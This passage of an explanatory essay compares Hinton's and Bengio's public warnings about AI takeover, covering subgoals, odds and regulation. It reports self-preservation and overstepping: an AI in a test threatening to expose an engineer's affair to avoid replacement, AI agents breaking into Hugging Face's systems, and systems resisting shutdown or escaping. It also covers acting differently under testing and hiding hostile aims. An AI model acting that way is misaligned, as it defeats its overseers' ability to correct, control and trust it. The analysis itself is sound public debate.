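Hinton's reply about data concerns the future more than the present. Fortune (2026) reports his argument that a language model can reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts something else it believes. The contradiction is a sign that something is wrong, so the model can learn without new data. He said this could make models "hugely smarter without a lot more data", that Hassabis agreed, and that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. In Hobart he compared this with Go, where early programs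 copied expert moves and could never surpass the experts, but later ones played against themselves until people could no longer beat them.

Go is an easy case because its rules settle who won. A contradiction between two beliefs shows that at least one is false, but not which one. Mathematics has proofs that a program can check step by step, so Hinton's forecast is more plausible there than in history or medicine, where a model might resolve the contradiction by dropping the true belief. In his reply, Hinton doesn't dispute that people learn more from each example, but if he is right, machines may not need to match them.

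Knowing more is also different from being more intelligent, which Marcus takes to mean reasoning flexibly and reliably about unfamiliar things. Hinton accepts the distinction, having told the BBC that GPT-4 knew far more than any person but reasoned less well. But he also thinks that knowledge on this scale produces a kind of intelligence, because a network with far more facts than connections has to find what the facts have in common. Storing one shared pattern takes less room than storing two separate ones. In Hobart he said he had asked GPT-4, without web access, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions with exponential growth, on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton's explanation is plausible, but one good answer is weak evidence for it.

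Hinton himself has overlooked the difference between a skill and a job. Marcus reminded him that in 2016 he had said it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists", because deep learning would soon read scans better. Seven years later, Marcus wrote, machines had replaced none. According to CEOInterviews, Hinton has since conceded the mistake and attributed it partly to not fully understanding what radiologists do, and partly to the elastic demand for health care, meaning that people use more of it when it becomes easier to provide.

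### Does predicting the next word take understanding?

On 60 Minutes, Hinton accepted the usual description of chatbots, that they only predict the next word, but denied that this makes them stupid. "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately," he said. Suppose a customer in a story buys three coffees at four dollars each and pays with a twenty-dollar note, and the text stops at "her change was". A program that can multiply and subtract will predict eight dollars, while one that has learned only that amounts of money tend to follow such words will usually guess wrong. Training rewards whatever improves the prediction, and sometimes working out the answer improves it most.

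Marcus replied that with a large enough database, a program could do "a half decent job" of predicting text by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. He wrote that he could do this with Ancient Greek without understanding any of it. Hinton and Marcus can both be right, because Hinton's claim is about predicting very accurately and Marcus's is about predicting fairly well. They then disagree about how well chatbots predict and how they do it, though Marcus concedes that chatbots aren't just looking things up.

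Hinton's account of how they do it goes back to a tiny network he built in 1985. Each of its sentences gave a person, a relation and a second person, and the network had to predict the last word. Daniliants' *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of Hinton's lectures, says the network covered 24 people and 12 relations and represented each person as a list of six numbers. If one of those numbers comes to stand for the person's generation, the relation "mother" points one generation up, which rules out most of the 24 people. Because the network stored features like this instead of sentences, it could complete sentences it had never seen, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the abstract of his 2025 talk there.

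He thinks today's models are descendants of this network and that people understand language in much the same way. In Hobart he used the made-up sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan". Listeners know at once roughly what "scrummed" means, because the features of the other words leave little room for anything else. He also likes to ask, as he did with Hari Sreenivasan on Amanpour and Company, which would be which if all cats had to be one sex and all dogs the other. The question makes no biological sense, but he said it is obvious, without any reasoning, that the cats would be female, because the brain's pattern for "cat" is more like its pattern for "woman". He later told the University of Edinburgh that some women he had asked didn't find it obvious. In the Sreenivasan interview he complained that critics who dismiss this kind of association as mere statistics talk "as if statistical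 correlations aren't understanding".

Marcus's best counterexample is that a chatbot could learn that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son and yet fail to infer that she is his mother. Training on next-word prediction may explain this, because text that names one of the pair first gives the model practice in going from that person to the other, but not in going back. A person who understands what a son is can infer the reverse without practice. So a model can predict text well and still lack something most people would count as part of understanding the relation.

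In a talk in Toronto in October 2023, Hinton responded to Marcus. He said that people who think neural networks paste together text from the web don't understand how they work, because "they're not storing any text", only weights, and that Marcus was therefore making up a plausible story, just as chatbots do. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, Marcus replied that he had called the pasting an analogy, and that chatbots had reproduced long passages of New York Times articles almost word for word, as the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI showed. Hinton is right that the network contains no file of articles, but weights that can regenerate an article have stored it for practical purposes. Reproducing some passages from memory doesn't mean that chatbots produce all their text that way, and a new riddle is a fairer test of that than articles from a famous newspaper.

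Hinton has a better reply to the complaint that chatbots make things up. He says people do the same when they remember. His example is John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified under oath about Watergate without knowing that tapes existed, and described in plausible detail meetings that had never happened. Marcus answers that people rarely make things up wholesale, and that similar errors can have different causes. He attributes the chicken to an illustrator called Gary, who once worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. This sounds rather like a muddled human memory, so it helps Hinton more than Marcus intends. But most people, asked about a stranger's pets, would realize they didn't know the answer.

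### The house-painting riddle

On 60 Minutes, Hinton offered as evidence a riddle he had devised for GPT-4. He typed that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow and that yellow paint fades to white within a year, then asked what he should do if he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 began to respond within a second, recommending that he repaint the blue rooms but not the yellow ones, which would fade to white before the deadline. Repainting the yellow rooms would waste resources, according to its answer, and the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "Oh! I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. When Pelley asked whether he believed that GPT-4 understands, he said it "definitely" does.

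The answer shows that GPT-4 could combine several facts correctly on at least one occasion. It had to compare one year with two, separate the rooms that would change by themselves from those that wouldn't, and recommend doing nothing about the yellow ones, although the question implies that something should be done. If Hinton's wording was new, GPT-4 could not have answered just by copying the nearest sentence from the web. The remark that surprised him is harder to judge, because CBS broadcast only fragments. GPT-4 may have made the good point that fresh white paint wouldn't match the faded yellow in the other rooms, or the poor one that the old yellow would spoil the new white.

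One answer cannot show how often GPT-4 gets such problems right. Marcus accused the programme of confirmation bias for showing a success and none of the failures that other researchers had collected, such as a chatbot's answer that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. A more informative test would change the riddle dozens of times and measure the proportion of correct answers. For example, if yellow paint took three years to fade, the yellow rooms would need painting, and a model that had merely learned to answer "leave the yellow" would be wrong.

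Even a perfect score might not settle whether GPT-4 understands, since the word has no agreed definition. Hinton uses it for what a system can do with language. He told Sreenivasan that if a chatbot began telling him about Beyoncé, he would realise that it thought he was a teenage girl, and that "thinks" there has its ordinary meaning. He also suspects his critics of changing their standard for understanding. When he was a student in Edinburgh, AI researchers took it as proof of understanding that a simulated robot could obey an instruction to move the block on top of the green one into the blue box. He complained that those who dismiss neural networks won't accept the same evidence from them. The complaint is fair against anyone who did change their standard, but Marcus has consistently used reliability as his.

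### Why a machine would want control

On the PBS NewsHour, Hinton explained how a machine that sets its own subgoals might come to seek power. He told the May 2023 conference that AI, unlike people, has no built-in drives to find food and stay alive, but his "big worry" was that someone would "wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals". People have good reason to do this, because an assistant that can't break a task into parts isn't much use. A year later he told the University of Edinburgh that engineers would also have to give a robot some sense of self-preservation to stop it from damaging itself, and called that the beginning of "a slippery path" to desires of its own.

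By the time of his Hobart lecture, Hinton expected any superintelligent agent to quickly derive the subgoals of staying alive and getting more power. He supported this with a test in which an AI system facing replacement threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. In this argument, nobody needs to build in self-preservation, because a system that has been switched off can't finish its task, whatever the task is.

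Whether a system would pursue control just because it is useful depends partly on its goal. A program asked to book a taxi would have little reason to, because gaining control would take longer than booking the taxi. The argument is stronger for a large, long-lasting goal that people might obstruct, such as cutting a country's carbon emissions, and weaker for a system whose goals weigh against overriding people. Hinton accepts that the wish for control is not inevitable, since his abstract calls preventing it the most urgent research question in AI. He is worried because nobody knows how to prevent it. He told the University of Edinburgh that keeping superintelligent beings under control was "improbable, but maybe possible". LeCun rejects this whole step of the argument because he denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

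Viewers of 60 Minutes did not hear the argument about subgoals, even when Pelley asked why machines would want to take over. Hinton replied that it wasn't clear anyone could stop them from ever wanting to, which is a reason not to rule out a takeover but not a reason to expect one. Marcus responded that he worried much more about bad actors misusing AI, though he agreed that nobody could fully rule out machines that want to take over.

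In the Romanes Lecture, Hinton gave a version of the evolutionary argument he had made to Lazarus, this time based on resources rather than copying. According to Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, he argued that the superintelligence that grabs the most resources becomes the smartest, and that selection favours the more aggressive systems. This seems to conflict with Hinton's suggestion in the lecture's abstract that digital intelligences "did not evolve" and so should be less prone to wars. The two claims are compatible if he means that these systems start out peaceful and that competition would change them. In that case, much of the risk depends on how many superintelligences there are and who sets them against each other, which is up to companies and governments as much as the machines.

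### "Just turn them off"

Pelley also asked what Hinton would say to someone who thought people could simply turn off a malevolent system. Hinton replied that such systems "will be able to manipulate people", again citing the novels and the Machiavelli that the systems will have read. The people able to turn a system off might not even try, because, as he had told the conference in May, "You won't realize what's going on."

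Marcus, who disputed much of the interview, called this "totally right". He added that a chatbot can manipulate people without understanding Machiavelli, because it only has to repeat the right bits. So someone who thinks next-word prediction involves no understanding can still accept this part of the argument. Hinton ties it to understanding more closely than he needs to. He ended the interview by saying that these systems do understand, and that this is why people must think hard about what happens next.

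In his answer to Pelley, Hinton moves quickly from reading about manipulation to being good at it, but many people have read Machiavelli without becoming good politicians. A system also has to reach people to persuade them, and a company could keep those who control the power supply away from it, or require several of them to agree to any change in the arrangements. That would be practical for a system in a laboratory but much harder for a product that millions of people talk to every day and that businesses depend on, because many users would object to losing it even without being manipulated.

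Copying also makes the switch less useful. Turning off one computer does nothing to a model whose weights are stored elsewhere, so people would have to find every copy. Stored weights, though, do nothing until somebody runs them, which takes chips and electricity. Hinton said at the conference that digital intelligence might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running". As long as machines need people for that, people have more control over them than his answer to Pelley implies. But a system that could plan ahead would have a reason to hide any hostile aim until it no longer needed people.

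One possible safeguard is to build systems, often called oracles, that only answer questions and never act. CEOInterviews reports that Hinton has recently become slightly more optimistic about designing oracles or systems that care about people. An oracle would address his worry about subgoals more than his worry about persuasion, since it could still influence the people who listen to it.

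## Hinton after the Nobel Prize and the odds he has stated

Hinton called for more AI safety research in a phone interview on 8 October 2024, soon after he learned he had won the Nobel Prize. Adam Smith of the prize's website asked him what could be done about the fears he had expressed. In the transcript, the Nobel Prize's *First reactions* (2024), Hinton compares AI with climate change, for which he says everybody knows the remedy is to stop burning carbon and only the political will is missing. He had no such "simple recipe" for AI. He thought people had a few years to find out whether they could deal with the threat of an AI takeover, and that governments could help by forcing big companies to spend more on safety research, so that firms like OpenAI "can't just put safety research on the back burner".

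Smith asked about the Asilomar conferences, where biologists agreed in the 1970s on safety rules for genetic engineering. Hinton admired them as a model but expected AI to be much harder to restrain, because it has many more practical uses than the biologists' techniques did.

He also hoped the prize would make him "more credible" when he says that chatbots understand what they are saying. The doubters he had in mind were linguists who follow Noam Chomsky. The website's introduction to the call presents this more broadly, as a hope that people will take his fears more seriously.

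At a press conference the same day, recorded in the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), he was more specific about the research. He wanted many of the best young researchers to work on safety, and governments to make large companies give them computing power. That would meet an objection to his 2023 view that only developers can run the necessary experiments, since outsiders with enough computing power could run some of them too.

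By the time of the Nobel banquet in Stockholm on 10 December, Hinton had lost much of his trust in the companies. In May 2023 he had told Jake Tapper of CNN that they were the people most likely to see how to keep AI under control. At the banquet he said there was now evidence that if companies "motivated by short-term profits" create beings more intelligent than people, "our safety will not be the top priority" (Hinton (2024), in *Banquet speech*). He did not say what the evidence was. The short speech began with the productivity gains AI could bring and moved on to harms people do with it, such as surveillance, phishing, new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets. It ended with the existential threat, and Hinton said the new beings "are no longer science fiction."

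### The figures

Four days before the banquet, Hinton called people "crazy" if they are sure that all will be well or sure that machines will take over (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). Interviewers have repeatedly asked him for a probability. When Lazarus pressed him in 2023, he said 50 percent, meaning that he had no idea. He gave a more considered answer in June 2024, in a recorded question session with METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do. His own impression was that the chance of catastrophe was above 50 percent, but he lowered it to between 10 and 20 percent after taking everything into account, including what other people think.

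He gave the lower range again in December 2024 on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, this time for human extinction within three decades. Афиша Daily's Russian report *«Крестный отец» ИИ выше оценил вероятность технологического апокалипсиса в ближайшие 30 лет* treated this as an increase because he had previously spoken of 10 percent, but it was no higher than the range he had given in June. The Consumers' Association of Penang's *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations* adds that he thought AI was developing "much faster" than he had expected.

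In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI eventually taking control from people, according to TechSpot, and Fortune quotes him describing this as AI that will "just take over". That July the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed him on stage, and Digital Watch's summary, *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), gives his estimate as a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. On 28 December he was Tapper's guest again on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) and said "we will be toast" if nobody finds a solution. He also repeated his estimate of 10 to 20 percent, for AI taking over the world, according to Sozai's summary and transcript, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns*.

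On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that neither his employer nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", and that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was "correct" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. The following day Victoria Derbyshire put the same figure to Hinton on the BBC's Newsnight, and he called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent, and that nobody "really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

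| Date | Programme | Event | Odds | Time span | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | METR question session (online video) | Catastrophe caused by AI | 10–20%; above 50% as his own impression | None reported | The lower figure allows for other people's views |
| 6 December 2024 | Nobel Prize interview | AI becomes more intelligent than people | 50% | 5 to 20 years, revised to 4 to 19 | "It may be much longer" |
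| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4, Today | Human extinction | 10–20% | 30 years | None reported |
| April 2025 | CBS | AI takes control from people | 10–20% | None ("eventually") | None reported |
| 9 July 2025 | Interview with Nicholas Thompson | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20% | 20 years | The wording comes from a summary |
| 28 December 2025 | CNN, State of the Union | AI takes over the world | 10–20% | None ("eventually") | None reported |
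| 9 September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | AI kills all humans | 10%, offered by the interviewer | 10 years | Nobody can give a sensible estimate |

Hinton gave no odds in two other broadcasts in late 2026. In September he told CNN that there was "a real possibility it could destroy us" (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by legendary computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton*). In November he told Channel 4 News in Britain that there was a significant chance of a superintelligent AI turning against humanity.

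### Did his view change?

The CBS and CNN figures are the easiest to compare because both are for AI taking control and neither has a time limit. Hinton gave the same range both times, eight months apart.

Only the Radio 4 and Newsnight figures are for extinction within a stated period, and at first sight the later one, from Newsnight, is much more alarming. If the risk were the same in every decade, a 10 percent chance of extinction in ten years would mean a 27 percent chance over 30 years (1 − 0.9³), well above the 10 to 20 percent he gave on Radio 4. The Radio 4 range would be equivalent to only about 3.5 to 7 percent over ten years.

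The two answers are consistent if nearly all the danger falls in the next decade, and Hinton may well think it does. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), a Hungarian account of his November interview with the Guardian, reports his view that people will know within ten years, perhaps sooner, whether humanity can handle the dangers. But his Newsnight answer is weak evidence of his own best guess, because Derbyshire supplied the number and someone whose guess was 5 percent could also call 10 percent "not unreasonable".

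Hinton gives much the same range for an AI takeover as for human extinction caused by one. If both chances are 10 to 20 percent, nearly every takeover must end in extinction, which he doesn't seem to believe. He has said that machines might keep people around to run the power stations, and his favourite remedy is a world in which machines are in charge and look after people. The range is more likely his general answer to how worried to be.

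The 50 percent Hinton gave in the Nobel interview was the chance of superhuman AI arriving, not of a disaster, but it affects how to read his other odds. If superhuman AI has only an even chance of arriving in time to do harm, an overall risk of 10 to 20 percent means a risk of 20 to 40 percent once it exists. He got his revised range of 4 to 19 years by subtracting a year from his guess of a year earlier, so nothing that happened in AI during 2024 had changed when he expected it to arrive.

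Since June 2024, the questions have changed more than Hinton's answers. His own impression of the risk differs more from the figure he uses in public than his answers have differed over time. He adjusts the public figure towards the opinions of other informed people, which is sensible but means that 10 to 20 percent is not an independent estimate. A viewer who settles halfway between that figure and the view of someone like LeCun, who dismisses the danger, therefore counts the sceptics twice.

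### What the numbers are for

None of these figures has a statistical basis, because there are no earlier cases of a species building something cleverer than itself, a reason Hinton gave himself on Newsnight. He told the Guardian that the numbers are meant to convey that the risk is serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that people wouldn't get on a bus if they were told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that with AI "you don't get a second chance".

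The bus analogy explains why precision doesn't matter, since nobody would board a bus with a 5 percent or a 20 percent risk of crashing. The estimate still has to be roughly right, though. People board real buses every day knowing that a few crash, and someone who puts the danger from AI at one in ten thousand could say that AI is like those buses. The passenger also gains nothing from the dangerous bus that a later one wouldn't provide. But a patient with a fatal disease will accept an operation with a 10 percent risk of death, and Hinton himself expects great benefits for medicine. His point about second chances is stronger, because an operation puts only the patient at risk.

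He also became more concrete about how people might die. In 2023 he had told CNN's viewers that AI could manipulate people, but he hadn't explained how that would kill anyone. On Newsnight he mentioned biological and computer viruses, devastating cyber-attacks and "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". He didn't explain how any of these weapons would kill everyone. His argument depends mostly on the condition "if it wanted to", and he told Derbyshire that the task was to design AI so that it won't want to.

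### Money and a regulator

Hinton has kept asking for more spending on safety research since 2023, but he no longer expects companies to increase it voluntarily. On Radio 4, he said government regulation is "the only thing that can force those big companies" to do more safety research. In his CNN interview a year later, he called for mandatory safety tests of chatbots.

His most developed version of this idea came in the Guardian interview, published on 3 November 2026. He wants something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. *We would have been better off never developing it*, in Tom's Guide, quotes him as saying that a developer should have to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. His example was thalidomide, a 1950s drug that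 caused severe birth defects. He said that releasing it and then suing "isn't the right way to do it", and accused the big technology companies of asking for that approach. According to Portfolio, he also supports a plan backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, including Germany, Canada and Singapore, for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and shared standards for the most advanced models.

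President Trump prefers to let the companies regulate themselves. Hinton replied that tobacco companies would have liked to design the warnings on their own packets, in tiny dark grey type on black. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the companies' case at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where he said that requiring European-style government approval could be "disastrous" for innovation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

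The comparison with drugs suits ordinary harms better than a takeover. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in a thousand, testers can find out by asking enough questions. If they see no failures in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 percent sure that the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Nobody can run 3,000 trials of whether a superintelligence would seize control. Clean results may also be less reliable for AI than for medicines, because AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. Hinton told the Telegraph in October 2026 about research suggesting that they do.

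Another difficulty is that models can cause harm before they are released. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator that examines models only on their way to market would not have prevented this. It would need powers over training and internal use as well.

### AI as a mother

Hinton's proposal for making AI safe, which testing alone cannot do, began as an aside. In 2023 he said there were few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and by December 2024 he was citing one, a baby controlling its mother. He told Radio 4 listeners that they would be like three-year-olds next to AI. By August 2025 he had made the mother and baby relationship his plan for AI: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune (2025)).

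Hinton believes that machines will become more intelligent than people and that people won't be able to control them by force or cunning. A baby has neither, but it gets its way because evolution has made its mother want it to thrive and care about its crying. He therefore thinks developers should stop trying to make AI obedient and try to make it care about people. In his 2025 Time article, *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, he suggests giving up the idea of AI as an intelligent assistant and writes that if AIs "care about us more than they care about themselves, we may survive". He expects countries to cooperate on this because they all want to survive.

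In an interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton responded to the worry that an AI able to rewrite its own program would delete the part that cares about people. He said most human mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instinct even if doing so would make their lives easier. A mother who considers losing that instinct judges the loss as someone who loves her child. Hinton also suggested that other AI mothers could restrain one that went bad.

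This is a good answer, but it applies equally to a system whose care is slightly wrong. An AI that looks after people's safety but neglects their freedom will have the same reason to resist correction. Developers would therefore have to get the caring right before the system became too powerful to change.

Researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would put human safety first. Hinton says so himself, and IBTimes UK makes the same objection. Backpropagation rewards outputs, so engineers can train a system to give caring answers, but they can't easily tell whether it cares or has only learned what caring answers look like. Those two kinds of system may behave differently in situations that never came up in training. The nearest thing to a method in Hinton's interviews is to choose the training examples better. He said in the Nobel interview that chatbots learn from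 everything their makers can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no parent would use to teach a child to read. Cleaner examples would probably help with manners and perhaps with values, but they don't settle what a system will do when it is far more capable than anyone it learned from.

Hinton's example of a mother and baby doesn't fully support his argument. He concedes that the two differ little in intelligence, whereas he expects the gap between people and superintelligence to be enormous. Evolution favored maternal care because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants, while companies keep the models that customers want. Mothers also care most about their own children, and it is unclear who would count as an AI's child among eight billion people who disagree with each other.

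If Hinton's idea worked, people would survive but lose control, just as a baby doesn't decide where the family lives. He told Zhao that the heads of technology companies would resist the idea because they assume that people must remain in charge. Many other people would resist it too.

Hinton also believes that some existing systems may already have subjective experiences, which goes further than his 2023 remark that they would eventually be conscious. The researchers Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi rejected that view in a commentary in Nature in October 2026. His proposal to give AI maternal instincts does not depend on this view, because a machine that reliably protected people but felt nothing would be as safe as one that loved them.

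### Waiting for Chernobyl

In the Guardian interview, Hinton predicted an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear accident of 1986, by the end of 2026 or in 2027. According to УНІАН's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* (2026), a Ukrainian report, his examples were an AI attack on electricity generation and a week-long shutdown of the financial system. He compared the Hugging Face break-in to Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown at an American power station in 1979, which alarmed people but did far less damage than Chernobyl. He thinks the world would recover from an AI Chernobyl and that its leaders, except for Trump, would finally pay attention.

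Others expect something similar. УНІАН cites an October report by the American news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for a first AI disaster and that specialists expect one within six to twelve months. But a week without banks would be weak evidence about the chance of extinction. It would count as misuse by Hinton's definition if criminals used AI to cause it, and would be better evidence for his fear of takeover if AI agents caused it against their makers' instructions.

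He repeated the prediction that month to Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News, and said a superintelligence might also attack people with viruses or by gaining access to nuclear weapons. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа reports that he wants companies to slow the race and not to let AI systems design their own successors until strict rules are in place. He praised Anthropic for talking openly about the risks of its products, but rejected the argument that the West must press on because China will, though he had used much the same argument against a pause in 2023. In the September CNN segment he said it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" before people understand how to live with them.

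Hinton's views on policy have therefore changed more than his odds, and so has his opinion of the industry's leaders. He told the Guardian he believes that Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, understand the risks and would "rather have the money". He has also become slightly more negative about his own work. In Stockholm in 2024 he said he didn't regret it, though he wished he had thought about safety sooner (CJME). Two years later he told the Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it".

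TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports that Hinton still refuses to be called a doomer and believes that AI could bring a much better future. He told the Guardian, "My gut is that we're still in control," and thought people might well stay safe if they made a big effort.

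## Bengio's broadcast warnings about autonomous AI systems

Unlike Hinton, Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause. They agree about most of the science, including the advantage digital systems gain from copying themselves. On air, though, Bengio has talked less about how clever machines will become and more about agents that pursue their own goals and resist being stopped.

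### On air in 2023

In late May 2023 Bengio gave the BBC an interview that dealt largely with rules. He wanted governments to register the companies that build systems like ChatGPT and to audit them, which he called "just the minimum thing we do for any other sector", such as aircraft or medicines, according to Fortune. He also wanted the people who work on these systems to have ethical training and a kind of certification. He compared AI with climate change, where it would have been better not to put the carbon in the atmosphere but it is "never too late to improve". (He later rejected the BBC's headline, which had him feeling "lost" over his life's work.)

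On The New Yorker Radio Hour the same year, the host, David Remnick, asked Sam Altman whether an AI might rewrite its own code and break free of human control. Altman called this very unlikely. Bengio asked whether Altman meant today's systems or future ones. He agreed about today's systems but saw "a real risk" with future ones, though one that "we don't understand well enough".

In Bengio's scenario, scientists work out how to build an autonomous AI whose goals conflict with people's, and perhaps also how to build a safe one. The laboratories might choose the safe one, but somebody elsewhere could choose the other. This needn't take much money, because a person can change what a chatbot does by giving it different instructions. Auto-GPT, then a new program, already made ChatGPT pursue whatever goal a user typed and set its own subgoals. Connected to the internet, such a system could pay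 people to do things for it. The result could be catastrophic if a system smarter than humans took ChatGPT's place, which Bengio thought might be possible in as few as five years.

Bengio thought putting AI into weapons would raise the danger further. He recalled a Russian officer who judged an alarm to be false and disobeyed instructions that could have led to a nuclear exchange, and he thought a machine might not make that judgement. He took nuclear arms control as his model for a remedy, since countries negotiate when they would all lose from a catastrophe. He wanted experts, not legislators, to write the detailed rules, because the technology changes so quickly.

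### How a rogue AI could arise

Bengio set out the reasoning behind these answers in a post of May 2023. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, and possibly to the whole species. His argument has five steps:

1. Machines can have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines.
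2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anyone can.
3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that does so.
4. Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity.
5. Nobody knows how to provide that guarantee, so someone could build a rogue AI as soon as researchers know how to build superintelligence.

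Bengio says that rejecting the first step requires believing either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on what the brain is made of. He illustrates the fourth step with an example in which people ask an AI to fix climate change. If their instructions are unclear about what counts as harm, the AI might design a virus to reduce the population, since people are the main obstacle.

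Bengio acknowledges that the five steps show only that a rogue AI is possible, and he describes several ways one might come about. The fastest is for somebody to build one on purpose. Few people want to kill everybody and hardly any of them could, but published instructions and cheap computing would give them the means. He notes that users took only a few months to get around ChatGPT's restrictions on violent and racist language. This route combines misuse with loss of control, which Hinton usually treats as separate dangers.

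A rogue AI could also appear without anyone wanting it. Bengio gives the example of a military system that is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Another possibility is wireheading, a term from experiments in which an animal keeps pressing a lever that stimulates the pleasure centre of its brain, until it dies of hunger or thirst. An AI that found a way to reward itself might pursue little else, and would then have a reason to stop people from interfering. Bengio compares this with companies. Society wants them to be useful but tells them to maximise profit within the law, and some lobby to change the law so that they can profit without being useful.

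Competition could produce the same result more slowly. Developers copy whatever works best, and systems with more autonomy may work better because they can act to gather information. Bengio thinks that after enough rounds of this, survival could become a system's dominant goal even though no one designed it to be.

His argument is weakest after the fifth step, where a rogue AI exists but has not yet harmed anyone. By then other people would probably have very capable AI systems too, and could use them for defence. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists safe AI systems among the things that might protect people. Whether they would be enough depends on the weapon. An AI that can find a flaw in a program can often help to repair it, but a new virus might spread around the world before anyone could make enough vaccine, even if an AI designed the vaccine very quickly.

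### The difference from Hinton

Bengio's second step is close to Hinton's argument about digital intelligence, which he has said Hinton explained well in a talk in Cambridge. Hinton shares Bengio's concern about subgoals, but they would disagree about what removes the danger. Bengio thinks a highly intelligent machine with no goals could be safe and "immensely useful", while Hinton thinks superintelligence is coming in the form of agents and that the hope is to give them the right motives.

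Hinton wants AI to care for people as a mother cares for a baby. Bengio gave nearly the opposite advice in his 2023 post. He warned researchers against their fascination with building humanlike machines that have emotions, and wrote that people should never design a survival instinct into AI, so AI systems "should not be like us at all". Bengio wants to avoid AI that pursues goals, and a machine that cared for people would still be pursuing one.

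Bengio's case also depends less on machines surpassing human intelligence than it did in 2023. The claims in his post concern superintelligent systems, but by September 2026 he was citing existing agents that had escaped. Even if machines never became much cleverer than people, many agents pursuing goals their makers didn't intend could still do enormous damage, though extinction would be much less likely.

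### From "could" to "can"

In October 2025 Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that major risks might appear in five to ten years, and that people should prepare in case they came sooner. News sites reported this as a new warning the following spring, but The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* traces it to the October interview, which Fortune had republished that week. The spring coverage is therefore not evidence that he became more alarmed in the first half of 2026.

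Bengio had told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. Days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told Business Today TV that companies were making AI systems ever more powerful without "the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake". The two statements are compatible if he had a solution that nobody had yet put into use.

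He also talked about self-preservation, which he had been warning about for several years. In 2023 he had described survival instincts as something to avoid creating. At Davos, according to Sharma's *Davos 2026* (2026), he said that laboratories were already seeing AI systems resist shutdown and try to "save themselves" by hacking other computers. Those reports come from experiments. When his interviewer asked whether AI was a weapon of mass destruction, he answered, "Not now, but it could become." He said the technology used to design medicines could also be used to design pathogens.

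The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave Bengio an example from outside the laboratory. On 15 September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He was careful about extinction. He called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and said that a shutdown of the banking system would also be very serious. He also said that AI might one day not need people to do things in the physical world. That would remove one reason Hinton had given for a hostile system to keep people alive, which was that it would need them to staff power stations.

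Five days later CTV, a Canadian network, broadcast his interview with Vassy Kapelos on Question Period. He said the summer's events made it clear that companies were building AIs with "their own goals that go against the intentions" of their developers, and that these systems "can escape", according to the English text of Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*. On the radio in 2023, he had said scientists might build such a system in a few years.

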